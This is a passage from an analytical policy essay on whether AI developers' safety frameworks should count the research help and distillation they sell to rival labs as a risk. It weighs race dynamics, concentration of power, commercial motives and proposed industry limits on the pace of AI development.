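Meta's 2025 framework covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons. It reserved its most serious rating for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a capability that competitors already offered would be less likely to qualify. xAI's framework covered malicious use and loss of control but had no threshold for AI research. It did treat distillation as a safety matter. xAI, which reportedly trained on Claude's outputs itself, promised measures against the large-scale extraction of reasoning traces to stop the unauthorised spread of advanced AI.

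Fable 5 seems to be the only released model with limits on AI research that its developer justifies on safety grounds. Anthropic can exempt vetted outside scientists from its biology classifiers, because a vaccine researcher needs answers that others could use to cause harm. For frontier AI development, by contrast, Anthropic's own staff presumably have the freest access, and if the danger is a faster race, they are also the people most able to cause it.

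### The argument for counting faster competitors

The argument for adding rivals to the frameworks is that access to a leading model speeds up a rival's research, which shortens the leader's lead and leaves less time for safety work before someone builds a dangerous system. If the rival also distils the model, the new model may lack the original's safeguards. A developer that regards automated AI research as a catastrophic risk should therefore count both its own research and the research help it sells towards that risk.

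How much Claude speeds up a rival's research depends partly on the rival's computing power. Experiments suggest that AI greatly speeds up well-defined engineering tasks but speeds up a whole laboratory much less, because research also needs computing power. A Chinese developer with limited chips may be unable to test most of the ideas that Claude could help it implement. Google, Meta and SpaceX don't have this limit, and SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic. The rivals that Anthropic willingly serves therefore include some of those best able to use engineering help to build better models.

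Released models also lag behind the ones that developers use internally. Anthropic has kept Model 2 for its own use, and Mowshowitz suggests it may be doing so partly for fear of accelerating others. But a rival can gain from an older model even while the leader pulls further ahead.

A faster rival doesn't necessarily shorten the leader's lead, because the leader's room to delay depends on its closest competitor. If OpenAI is two months behind Anthropic and another developer is ten months behind, helping the last one catch up by four months leaves Anthropic with the same two-month lead. The help would matter only if that developer later overtook OpenAI, or if the number of developers near the frontier matters in itself. The number probably does matter, since each developer has to be careful and a safety agreement gets harder with every extra party, but this danger is separate from the loss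 of time.

A lead over competitors helps safety only if the leader uses the time for safety work. Suppose a leader needs three months to test a dangerous new model properly. If its lead shrinks from eight months to four, it can still finish the tests and release first, so safety is unaffected. If the lead shrinks further to two months, the leader has to choose between finishing the tests and staying ahead, which may reduce safety a great deal. If the leader would have released the model immediately anyway, none of these reductions affects safety.

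There is some evidence on both sides about how leading developers use their lead. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months. A company with a rival two weeks behind might well not have waited. But Axios reported in August that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, although it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

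Unlike the other points, the one about safeguards would hold even if distillation made nobody faster. It applies to student models but not to research help. A careful rival can add its own safeguards, and a careless one would probably have built a poorly protected model without distillation, though it would have taken longer.

The argument is sound for a rival that has plenty of chips and staff, is close enough to the frontier to change the leader's decisions, and has weaker safeguards than the leader, but it is much weaker for a small laboratory far behind. A framework could reflect this without banning anyone. Anthropic already estimates how much Claude speeds up its own research. It could also estimate the effect on its largest competing customers and publish a rough figure in its risk reports. The estimate would be poor at first because Anthropic can't see inside those companies, but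 it already publishes uncertain estimates of its own acceleration.

### Concentration of power

The opposite worry is that restricting rivals makes the leader too powerful. Anthropic's own framework supports this worry, since it gives "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" as a reason for having the automated research threshold. In February, Anthropic warned that automated research under human control "could disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". A company that sped up its own research while denying the same help to everyone else would make such a disruption more likely.

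Anthropic's main example is an authoritarian government that builds a self-reinforcing lead in AI and uses it to wage war or to watch its citizens. This example supports refusing Chinese-owned customers, if one accepts that their government would benefit, but not excluding an American or European start-up. Mowshowitz also complains that the measures Anthropic plans for the threshold do nothing about concentration of power. Better security protects the public by keeping thieves from taking Anthropic's models, but it leaves Anthropic's advantage intact.

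Selling access does less to preserve the balance of power than it might seem, because customers get an older model and the provider can cut them off or may block the requests that would help them most. A start-up that depends on Claude for its research is poorly placed to act as a check on Anthropic. Open-weight models preserve the balance better because they can't be withdrawn, but nobody can restrict their misuse.

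The best way to weigh the risk of one dominant developer against the risk of speeding up its rivals may change over time. While no developer is close to a runaway lead, giving rivals access mainly helps competition and adds only modest safety risk. If one developer began to move far ahead, the case for sharing would become stronger, because that company might soon have no equal. But giving a more powerful research model to several hurried rivals would also be more dangerous. Outside oversight of the leader would address its power without adding another competitor, though it would have to be much stronger than voluntary risk reports.

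### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

A developer that calls faster competitors a safety risk has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because refusing to help them protects its revenue. Calling the refusal a safety measure also makes it look public-spirited. According to Constantin, in the same October defence of Anthropic, Amodei cited turning away companies under Chinese control. That decision cost Anthropic sales, which is some evidence of sincerity, but it also kept the model from potential competitors.

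One way to distinguish safety motives from commercial ones is to ask whether a rule would change if the rival became safer. Anthropic's ban on building competing products would not change. Fable 5's limits fit a safety motive better because they also apply to people who don't compete with Anthropic, including academics, so the company loses goodwill and probably some business.

Anthropic removed evidence from METR's published assessment for fear of helping other developers. That concern may be justified and also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, because trade secrets and dangerous knowledge are often the same facts. An outside body with access to the evidence could decide which parts are too dangerous to publish, and it would have less to gain than Anthropic from withholding them.

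### What fast followers would do to a deal on pace

Several AI industry leaders now want to slow the industry down. Brinsa reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in September because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

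OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

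Distillation strengthens his objection. A developer that trains a model on Claude's programming sessions could make it a much better engineer while barely changing how well it predicts ordinary text, so the model could gain the skills needed to automate research and still stay within a perplexity limit.

An agreement would also have to account for developers that don't sign it. Suppose the leaders agree to work at half their normal pace, while an outsider eight months behind works at full speed. The outsider gains half a month of progress every month and catches up in 16 months. If it buys a model that makes it 25% faster, it gains three quarters of a month every month and catches up in less than 11 months. If the leaders stop completely, the outsider catches up in eight months without the purchased model and in 6.4 months with it.

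A slowdown also weakens the objection that customers get outdated models. When the leaders stop improving their models, the newest ones eventually go on sale, and outsiders can then do research with the same tools as the leaders' staff. An outsider that only imitated these models would get no further than the level where the leaders stopped, but one with its own research programme, as Alibaba appears to have, could use them to go past it.

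Leaders that foresee this may refuse to sign, or may leave the deal once an outsider gets close. Anthropic's existing commitments would no longer hold in much the same circumstances, since they depend on a significant lead or on every relevant competitor being careful. A lasting deal to limit the pace of AI development would probably need rules on sales as well as training. Members could keep selling research help to each other, because the limit binds them all, but would have to restrict sales to outside developers. Members could easily abuse such a rule to shut out new competitors, so any developer that accepted the same limits and inspections would need to be free to join.
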